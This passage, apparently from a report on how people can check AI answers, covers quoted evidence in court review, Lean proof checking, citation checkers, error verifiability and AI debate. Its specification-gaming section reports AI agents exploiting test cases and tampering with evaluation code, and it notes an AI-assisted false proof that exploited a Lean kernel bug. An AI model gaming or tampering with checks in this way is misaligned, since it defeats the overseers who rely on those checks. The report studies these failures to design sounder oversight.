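A later experiment seems to contradict them. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and chose which of five professions each person had. Everyone saw an AI's recommendation, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights agreed less often with wrong recommendations, but this benefit disappeared as the decisions became harder. On the hardest biographies, they agreed with wrong recommendations slightly more often than people who saw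 no highlights.

"Hard" means different things in the two experiments. A hard maze takes a long search but has one clear answer, and a drawn path removes the need to search. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but several professions seem plausible, and highlighted words don't show which is right. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. On easy biographies, people mostly knew the answer already and could see when the highlights didn't support the AI's answer.

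Before designing a screen that shows people evidence, an organisation should find out why its cases are hard. Quotations could help a lot if people spend most of their time looking for facts. But if they already have the facts and disagree about what follows from them, more quotations may only make the AI's answer look better supported.

### A trial of quoted evidence in court files

Debt cases require a lot of searching, and mistakes are common. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32 percent had errors that the company should have corrected first.

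The assistant selects its evidence before it writes an answer. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out passages from the relevant pages, and software looks for each passage in the file and discards any it can't find. The model writes its recommendation and explanation from the passages that remain. A reviewer can open the original page from any quotation and see the passage highlighted. The software check prevents invented quotations, though the model can still choose the wrong passage or misread the right one.

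The trial involved 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case, and decided whether each one met seven legal requirements. All the students had the files and the same checklist, but only a randomly chosen group saw the assistant's recommendations, explanations and quotations.

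Students were about 94 percent accurate with the assistant and about 88 percent accurate without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0 percent in relative terms, so they made a little over half as many errors with it. They were also 25.9 percent faster, saving about 13 seconds on each requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Fewer errors | Less time |
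|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and four-year limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 47%* | 34%* |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 62%* | 30%* |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 48%* | 31%* |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 60% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 57% | 30%* |
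| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 5% | 24%* |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.)

The three significant reductions in errors, including the largest at 62 percent, were all on requirements where reviewers have to search many pages for particular facts. The assistant saved hardly any time on proof of agreement, which reviewers can find in one place. It also saved less time on the ownership record, because reviewers have to reason about whether the documents connect one owner to the next. This is what one would expect if the assistant helps mainly by making answers easier to check.

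Students with the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. That would be synergy, but the average advantage was only about one point and could be due to chance.

Much of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary rejections. On the four-year limit, students without the assistant caught 91 percent of the 32 defects, but only 41 percent of their rejections were correct. With the assistant, they caught 97 percent, and 57 percent of their rejections were correct. Students with the assistant also caught 17 of the 18 cases in which a company had asked for more than its complaint allowed, compared with 11 without it. But of the 11 cases with defects serious enough to prevent any judgment, students caught nine with the assistant and eight without it. The trial is too small to show whether the assistant prevents the worst mistakes.

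#### Following the assistant's mistakes

To measure overreliance, Worledge and colleagues took every question where the assistant's recommendation was wrong and compared the answers of students who had seen it with those of students who had not. Students with the assistant corrected most of its mistakes but still tended to get fewer of these questions right than students without it, though the differences were small and involved few cases. Quotations therefore at best reduced the danger of following a wrong answer. On questions where the assistant was right, its advice corrected more errors than this overreliance introduced.

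The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the quotations, because no group received recommendations without them. The assistant might have improved accuracy almost as much by displaying only "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". It was more accurate alone than unaided students on every requirement, so students would have been more accurate even if they had just copied its answers.

The court's attorneys also differ from the students. They have often reviewed hundreds of cases, don't work from the trial's checklist, and have about four minutes per file instead of ten. The students rejected too many sound claims, whereas the court had rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests, even though six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. An assistant that reduces excessive rejections might be less helpful to people who reject almost nothing. Attorneys might also check less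 carefully after months of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the court that could show whether this happens.

### Whether people look at the evidence

People can't use evidence to catch a mistake if they don't read it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions after seeing an answer from an imaginary AI. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. When the answer included links, people opened at least one only 22 to 28 percent of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened any.

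| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why people agreed with wrong answers so often in the first row. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones.

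Opening the links was associated with better answers. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. People who opened a link still got most of these questions wrong, even though the sources were mostly accurate and relevant. They also spent about a minute longer on each question. Because people chose whether to open the links, those who did may have been more careful anyway.

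Links also affected people who never read them. Some participants wrote that an answer with links seemed more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had none. Judging answers by whether they had links helped here because the links were good. If an AI attaches links to everything, people can no longer use them to decide which answers to trust.

#### Evidence on the same screen

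People look at evidence much more often when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Each claim came with two documents that people could open on the same screen with a click. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

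These results differ greatly from those with the links, but the screen may not be the only reason. Participants in this experiment were explicitly judging whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and they may have taken fact-checking more seriously than trivia questions.

Some participants also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of why the AI was uncertain. Among those who saw no explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who saw one. Yet explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations that quote the documents make inconsistencies easier to notice. Reading one document instead of two may also have been enough.

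Overall, people used 73 percent of the AI's correct verdicts and 36 percent of its wrong ones. That is fairly good discrimination (a d′ of about 1.0), but everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents contributed to it. People who trusted the AI more were also more likely to follow it and less likely to report using the documents, which put them at greater risk of accepting its mistakes.

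#### Questioning the AI in ordinary conversations

In experiments, people know that someone is studying their answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked instead at 489,283 answers from AI chatbots, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations came from a collection of publicly shared chats and a collection of chats that users had agreed to release. In about 369,000 pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

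In 31.9 percent of these pairs, the answer appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address. The real gap is probably smaller, because the software that detected appeals to authority was right about two-thirds of the time in a small audit, and some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. But even after correcting for the software's errors, answers that appealed to authority outnumber those with a web address by about 16 to 1.

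Users questioned the AI in 28.7 percent of these replies. Biswas and Lin distinguish checking an answer, such as by asking "What is your source?", from challenging it by disputing or correcting it. Both were concentrated in certain conversations and were more common in technical help and information-seeking than in writing tasks. The wording of an answer was little help in predicting which of the two users would do, though they were slightly more likely to check than to challenge after the AI expressed uncertainty.

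The 28.7 percent figure doesn't measure how much of what people read they verified, because it leaves out answers to which nobody replied, and the records don't show whether users opened links or looked elsewhere. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" gets another answer from the same AI, which may give them nothing new to check. The AI would help more by providing the passage on which the claim depends.

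### How to present evidence

The deciding passage should appear word for word beside the recommendation, with a link to its place on the original page. The quotation should include enough surrounding text to show what the passage is about. In the debt court, "December 4, 2022" on its own could be the date of a payment, a letter or a sale of the debt.

Designers should put the passage above the AI's explanation, or show the explanation only on request. Kim and colleagues suggest putting sources first because a convincing explanation may make people less inclined to look at them. The explanation can then briefly say how the passage answers the question.

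The system should choose passages for their relevance to the question, whichever answer they support. For the four-year limit, it could show every passage that gives a date for the last payment, so a reviewer would notice at once if two of the dates differed. When the assistant reports that something is missing, it should list the pages it searched and show the closest passages it found. This doesn't prove that the evidence is absent, but it helps the reviewer decide where to look next.

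An organisation can test the screen by randomly showing reviewers one of three versions: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with an explanation, or the recommendation with quoted passages. If the passages work, reviewers will accept fewer wrong recommendations without accepting fewer right ones. If reviewers accept more of both, the passages are making the AI more persuasive rather than helping reviewers check its recommendations.

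#### Selective quotation

An accurate quotation can mislead if it leaves out something important. An assistant might quote a statement that the last payment was in December 2022 and omit an account record, 20 pages later, that puts it in 2018. The reviewer would find the quotation where the assistant said it was and wrongly conclude that the answer was right. Warren and colleagues warn that evidence taken out of context can be very persuasive, and that people may not notice the missing context in documents longer than those used in the study.

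To find out how often the assistant leaves out relevant passages, an organisation can have some reviewers decide a sample of cases by reading the whole file, without the assistant's quotations. If they often find such omissions, the quotations are not a safe basis for a decision.

#### Real sources that don't support the claim

Invented sources are the best-known failure. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court penalised lawyers for submitting fictitious rulings that an AI had generated. Anyone who searches for an invented ruling will find that it doesn't exist. A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, because the link works and someone has to read the text to notice the problem.

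In the debt court, a company's complaint may say that the last payment was in December 2022. Quoting the complaint proves that the company made this claim, but the law also requires supporting evidence in a sworn declaration. The assistant therefore splits the requirement into smaller questions and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can see which part a quotation supports. A program can also compare quotations with claims, though it makes mistakes too.

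#### Links nobody opens

A screen full of references looks well supported even if nobody opens the links, so the system should record how often reviewers open the original page and how long they stay there. A low rate may be fine if the quoted passage is already on the screen and settles the question. But if the screen shows only links and reviewers open them for 5 percent of the files, the court should treat its decisions on the other 95 percent as unchecked.

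## Letting a program check the answer

A reviewer who opens the quoted page may still misread it. For some questions, a simple program can decide whether an answer is right. The result then doesn't depend on who produced the answer or how convincing their explanation was.

This helps most when an answer, like the path through the maze, is much easier to check than to find. Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633. They can try dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and will succeed at the 24th, which is 89. If an AI answers 89 × 97, they can confirm it with one multiplication. As the numbers get longer, the work of searching grows much faster than the work of multiplying.

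### Computer-checked proofs

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer normally does the checking. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians.

LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts with a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. Lean's core program, the kernel, works out both sides, gets 2 for each and accepts the proof. The kernel rejects a longer proof unless every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results.

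Writing a proof in that much detail is the hard part. People took about 20 work-years to do it for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026, AI began to do this work for some of the longest proofs in mathematics.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took Wiles about a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes commented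 on priorities, but contributed no mathematics.

The agents made mistakes. On the last day, one approved a false lemma (a minor result used in a larger proof), and another found a counterexample. If none had noticed the error, they might have wasted hours trying to prove the lemma, but the kernel should still have rejected any attempted proof.

Anthropic's team then rebuilt the whole proof as a single project, which takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. The build fails if the proof contains an unproved step or relies on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A tool called comparator confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the proof. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, also compiled the code.

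In October 2026, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote a Lean version in 24 days.

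The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a fault in a published argument for it and use a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The theorem itself is true, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*.

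### What people still have to judge

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone has to check that the statement is the one they meant to prove. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard writes a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as properly written, but nobody could prove it, so someone would notice this mistake.

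A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone added the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*, a beginner could prove the statement. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it was a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The statement of Fermat's theorem is short enough to check by eye, but the statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no family. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the list leaves nothing out, because a missing group would make the theorem false. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove,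 so an expert should still read the definitions.

Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the paper's main result. OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and by Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code stated these papers' main results, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the program had checked them.

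The checker can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny, nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because two ways of running the same operation gave different results. Listing the axioms the proof uses reveals the problem, because the list includes an extra one. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a more serious bug, in the kernel itself, that could make Lean accept any statement (Lean, 2026). An AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture about whole numbers had exploited it. By the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they produced a fix an hour after receiving the report. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but it had another, since fixed, and someone could have written a proof that exploited both. A second checker makes a false proof much less likely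 to get through, but cannot rule it out.

A correct proof may also teach people very little. Claude described its own Fermat proof as "not readable as mathematics". A conference that wants authors to understand their results, as STOC does, has to test their understanding separately from the proof's correctness.

### Software tests

Most questions have no equivalent of Lean, so organisations have to use weaker checks. The most familiar is the software test, which runs a program on an example and compares the result with the expected one. A passing test shows only that the program works on that example.

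Suppose an AI writes a program for the debt court to check whether a company sued within four years of the last payment. One test uses a payment in 2019 and a complaint in 2024, which is too late. Another uses a payment in 2022 and a complaint in 2024, which is in time. If the program only subtracts the payment year from the complaint year, it passes both tests. But if the last payment was in January 2020 and the complaint came in November 2024, the program finds a difference of four years and wrongly allows the claim.

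More tests give better evidence that a program is reliable. If a program passes 300 tests chosen at random from real cases, its error rate is probably below 1 percent, because a program that failed 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. This estimate no longer holds if the cases change, or if the AI saw the tests while writing the program.

### Numbers in papers written by AI agents

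A program can also check whether a number in a report came from the work that supposedly produced it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each worked on 15 open research problems. People used the agents' files to label whether each of 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers had the right source.

About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might report 91.4 percent as the accuracy of its new method when that was the accuracy of the old one. Simply searching the files for each number accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers.

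The researchers built a stricter checker, which also tests whether the words around a number point to the right result. It compares each match with matches for nearby decoy numbers to guard against coincidences. People judged 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92 percent) traceable to the right source. But it certified only 23 percent of the claims it evaluated. Of the claims it did not certify, people judged 57 percent traceable in one sample and 72 percent in another.

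If these rates hold for a typical set of 100 claims, the checker certifies 23 and leaves 77 uncertified. Between 44 and 55 of those 77 are traceable, so someone who rejected them all would throw out more traceable claims than untraceable ones.

A language model with the same evidence recognised more of the traceable claims, but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using the two together. One way would be to let only the strict checker certify claims and use the model to choose which of the remaining claims people should review first. The checker confirms only where a number came from, so even a certified number may come from a badly designed experiment.

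### False alarms about citations

Other programs flag answers that they judge to be wrong. How far people can rely on a flag depends on how common wrong answers are, which is called the base rate. If *p* is the share of items that are bad, *D* the share of bad items that the program flags and *F* the share of good items that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are right = *pD* ÷ [*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*].

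Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested programs that look for fabricated or inaccurate citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working without tools, flagged 91.6 percent of the bad citations and 16.1 percent of the good ones. A two-stage system did better, with 99.0 and 3.7 percent. It first looks up each citation in databases and passes only the uncertain ones to Claude. (The researchers developed its first stage alongside the benchmark, so it may do worse elsewhere.)

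More than half of the citations in the benchmark are bad. The table applies the same rates to 10,000 citations with different numbers of bad ones.

| Bad citations in 10,000 | Checker | Bad ones caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Claude alone | 4,580 | 805 | 85% |
| 5,000 | Two stages | 4,950 | 185 | 96% |
| 100 | Claude alone | 92 | 1,594 | 5% |
| 100 | Two stages | 99 | 366 | 21% |
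| 10 | Claude alone | 9 | 1,608 | 0.6% |
| 10 | Two stages | 10 | 370 | 3% |

If 10 of 10,000 citations were bad, someone who spent ten minutes on each of Claude's flags would work for about 270 hours to find nine of the bad ones. With the two-stage system, finding all ten would take about 63 hours. The program makes the first check almost effortless, but the people who review its flags now do most of the verification work.

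Invalid citations may be even rarer in published papers. For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran 2.2 million citations from computer science papers through a checker, which flagged 2,530. Sixteen people spent about a month reviewing the flagged citations by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid. The checker had wrongly flagged fewer than one citation in a thousand, yet about 70 percent of its flags were false alarms.

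Xu and colleagues looked for citations whose titles they could not trace, while HALLMARK also includes real papers cited with the wrong authors or venue. Kim and colleagues found that leaving out such cases changes which checker ranks first, so an organisation should decide what it counts as a bad citation before it chooses a checker.

More searching can increase false alarms. When GPT-5.1 could look up citations in databases, it caught 96.7 percent of the bad ones, up from 83.7 percent, but wrongly flagged 47.8 percent of the good ones, up from 41.1 percent. It tended to flag a citation as soon as one search found no match. But a real paper can be missing from a database, so one failed search is weak evidence that the paper doesn't exist.

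### Dividing the work between the program and people

A checking program should return one of three results: right, wrong or undecided. "Wrong" should mean that the program found a contradiction, such as a product that doesn't equal 8,633. If it only failed to find support, the result is "undecided", and a person should look at the case. The screen should then show "not yet checked" instead of "failed", because a reviewer who sees "failed" may look for reasons to reject the answer.

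In the debt court, a program could check whether the complaint was filed within four years of the last payment, and whether the company is asking for more than its complaint allows. Reviewers would still have to confirm that the assistant had taken the right dates and amounts from the file. If two documents gave different dates for the last payment, the program would send the case to a reviewer instead of deciding it. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes a system that a team led from Tsinghua University uses to formalise parts of the classification of finite simple groups. The system stops when it finds doubtful material and refers it to people.

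People should also review a random sample of what the program certifies. Seven of the 85 numbers that the strict checker certified were not traceable. That error rate may be acceptable in a first draft, but not in a paper that a hospital uses to decide which drug to buy. Before adopting a program that flags problems, an organisation should run it on a few thousand of its own items and count the flags, to find out whether it has enough staff to review them.

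### Passing the check without doing the job

An AI may produce something that passes a check but doesn't serve the check's purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming. Suppose a file-compression program passes if compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged would pass, and someone could even prove in Lean that it always will, although it never makes a file smaller.

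Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite studies in which AI agents exploited test cases when the task was impossible, or tampered with the code that evaluated them. A court assistant could do something similar with less effort if the only check were that its quotations appear in the file. It could pass by quoting the court's name every time.

The remedy is to keep the check out of the AI's control and to test separately whether the answer serves its purpose. Lean's comparator does the first for proofs. One file holds the intended theorem, another holds the AI's proof, and a list names the axioms the proof may use. For software, people can write the tests themselves and hide some of them from the AI. They should also add a test that a useless answer would fail, such as whether the compressed file is smaller than the original or whether the quoted sentence contains a date.

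## Judging an answer when the AI's own argument is the only evidence

Many answers can't be checked against a source or by running a program. Suppose the manager of a chain of shops asks an AI whether a new training scheme caused last winter's rise in sales. The AI says it did and gives a page of statistical reasoning. The manager can't redo the analysis, and the AI probably knows more about statistics than anyone in the company. The manager can only read the reasoning and decide whether to believe it.

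If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer, an AI's argument will rarely help when it is the only evidence. But a flawed argument sometimes contains a mistake that an attentive reader notices, and researchers can measure how often that happens.

### Measuring whether a justification exposes mistakes

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, define error verifiability as how much a justification helps a reader tell whether the answer is correct. Readers judge each answer once with only the question and answer and once with the justification as well, and the two judgements can come from different readers. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the reader judged it correctly without the justification. For each group, they calculate how often readers judge correctly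 with the justification. Error verifiability is the average of these four rates.

| AI's answer | Judgement without the justification | Correct judgements with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted, a mistake | 0.30 |
| Wrong | Rejected, correctly | 0.80 |
| Right | Rejected, a mistake | 0.85 |
| Right | Accepted, correctly | 0.97 |

With these invented figures, error verifiability is (0.30 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.97) ÷ 4 = 0.73. Readers who accept every answer score 0, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.5. Readers who ignore the justification and repeat their earlier judgement score 0, 1, 0 and 1, also an average of 0.5.

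Plain accuracy would be misleading. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right. Without justifications, readers accept 800 of the right answers and reject 60 of the 100 wrong ones, so they judge 860 correctly. With the rates in the table, they judge 921 correctly. But they still catch only 60 wrong answers, because they now reject 12 of the 40 they used to accept and accept 12 of the 60 they used to reject. The whole gain comes from accepting more right answers. Averaging the four groups instead gives wrong answers half the weight, however rare they are.

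### More accurate models are not easier to check

Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on two sets of mathematics questions and three sets of factual questions, with three small language models as the readers. The more accurate models tended to have lower error verifiability, and the contrast was large on a set of school arithmetic problems.

| | Llama 3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 77.9% | 95.9% |
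| Error verifiability | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Wrong answers accepted without the justification, rejected with it | 59.5% | 7.3% |
| Wrong answers rejected without the justification, still rejected with it | 76.4% | 26.3% |
| Right answers rejected without the justification, accepted with it | 89.3% | 95.0% |
| Right answers accepted without the justification, still accepted with it | 96.3% | 99.1% |

The difference comes entirely from the wrong answers. When readers saw DeepSeek-V3's justifications, they accepted about 74 percent of the wrong answers that they had rejected without the justifications. One exception to the pattern is competition mathematics, where Llama 4 Maverick was right 90 percent of the time and had the highest error verifiability of all seven models.

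Better models may write more convincing justifications for wrong answers, but their mistakes may also be harder to see. Each set had 200 questions, so a model that is 96 percent accurate gets only about eight wrong, and those are probably the hardest. Some may be errors in the answer key, as in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking study. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test different justifications for the same wrong answers. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the shop manager, because the remaining mistakes are harder to catch either way.

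Zhu and colleagues also followed two models through the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They say error verifiability barely changed, but in all eight comparisons in their tables it rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from start to finish. Nearly all of that gain came from readers getting better at recognising right answers. In all eight comparisons, readers got worse at rejecting the wrong answers that they had rejected when shown no justification.

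#### Rewording and outside information

Improving how a justification is written may not make it easier to check. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose or in fewer words. On school arithmetic, all three styles lowered error verifiability for every model tested. On competition mathematics, the effects were small and mixed.

Making the AI sound unsure when its confidence was low hardly helped either, with gains typically below 0.02. Making it sound unsure about everything usually worked at least as well, because the models' low confidence was not a reliable enough sign of a wrong answer.

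Adding information from outside the original justification worked better. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem, then rewrote the justification to show where they disagreed. This raised error verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08. It did not help consistently with factual questions, because comparing attempts can't show whether a claim is true. For those questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim separately, and the rewritten justification included a visible note beside every claim that was false or that Claude could not verify. This raised error verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09, but it requires an AI that knows more than the one being checked, and anyone who has such an AI could ask it the original question instead.

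### Whether language models can stand in for human readers

In the only part of this research that involved people, nineteen university students judged whether answers to competition mathematics problems were correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Half the answers were wrong. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the justification. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152. There is no sign that justifications helped these students, but the study is far too small to show that they did harm.

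The evidence is weaker than it sounds for Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that language models agree with people well enough to replace them as readers. Models that judged the answer alone, without reasoning first, were right only 55 percent of the time and hardly agreed with the students. When the models could reason first or see the justification, they were about as accurate as the students, and Cohen's kappa for the agreement between their verdicts was about 0.5.

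If the models and the students each call about half of the answers correct, a kappa of 0.5 means they gave the same verdict about 75 percent of the time. That is close to the 72 percent expected from two readers who are right 85 and 81 percent of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated. So the models and the students mostly misjudged different answers. Model readers are a cheap way to screen many styles of justification, but an organisation should test the best few on its own staff.

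### Reasoning that displaces what people know

Sometimes the person knows something the AI doesn't. The shop manager may remember that a competitor closed last winter. A convincing argument from the AI could then lead the manager to give that knowledge too little weight.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to play hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and the correct decision came from a formula that gave personality fit the most weight. Participants judged 20 candidates using only the education and experience ratings, then 20 using all three. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had the personality rating, and the researchers told participants this before the second 20. Participants made each decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then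 change their answer. One group saw only the recommendation, while the other groups also saw either a brief or a long version of the AI's reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the personality rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

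People in every group used the extra rating, but those who saw the AI's reasoning gained significantly less from it. They kept agreeing with the AI more often even though they knew it lacked the most important fact. Brief reasoning had about the same effect as long reasoning, so shortening it would not help. Answering first did not prevent the effect either.

Chen and colleagues call the result a rise in trust, but these figures measure agreement. The smaller gain also doesn't prove that the final decisions were worse. The reasoning had modestly raised accuracy on the first 20 candidates, where the AI was better than the people, so the groups given reasoning had less room to improve. The participants were also amateurs applying a simple formula. Professionals might be more confident in their own knowledge, or more impressed by reasoning in the language of their field.

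The researchers propose studying systems that ask people what they know before making a final recommendation. The shop manager could then mention the competitor's closure, and the AI could redo its analysis. This would work only if people realise which facts they have that the AI lacks.

### Two AIs that argue with each other

If people can't find the flaw in an argument, another AI might find it for them. "AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018) proposes having two equally capable AIs defend opposing answers while a less capable judge decides which is right. The method assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

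In the shop example, a second AI might point out that the training scheme began in December, when sales rise every year. The manager might not have thought of this, but can see at once that it is true and that it matters. The judge in a debate only has to settle the point the two sides disagree on, rather than redo the whole analysis.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results as mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one reason is that a lone adviser often obscured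 the relevant evidence, with no opponent to point it out.

These comparisons favoured debate. The lone adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, whereas an organisation would normally use an AI that is usually right. Some of the benefit also came from debaters quoting a text hidden from the judge. Quotes help a judge find evidence, but a benefit from them does not show that the judge can weigh a difficult argument.

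#### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues' experiments, with 507 people, used no hidden text and covered ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

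In the main debate group, correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain. With a lone adviser, they went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The 16-point gain probably exaggerates the benefit, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Calculated from the percentages, correct answers across all three groups rose from about 48 to 59 percent. That is still a worthwhile improvement, but people were wrong about 40 percent of the time even after reading a debate.

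Discussing the debate with other people barely changed accuracy. Combining people's separate verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, did better, at 65.3 percent. Individuals who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74 percent of the time. An organisation could therefore act on confident verdicts and look for better evidence in the other cases.

Language models reacted differently to the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent as a judge, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that fall could be due to chance. Many debate experiments use only models as judges, and these results are a reason not to assume that people would respond the same way.

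#### A single critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) describes experiments of this kind, in which all the judges were language models. One AI solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second AI, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Neither AI had to defend an answer it had not chosen, and the judge could see the whole problem.

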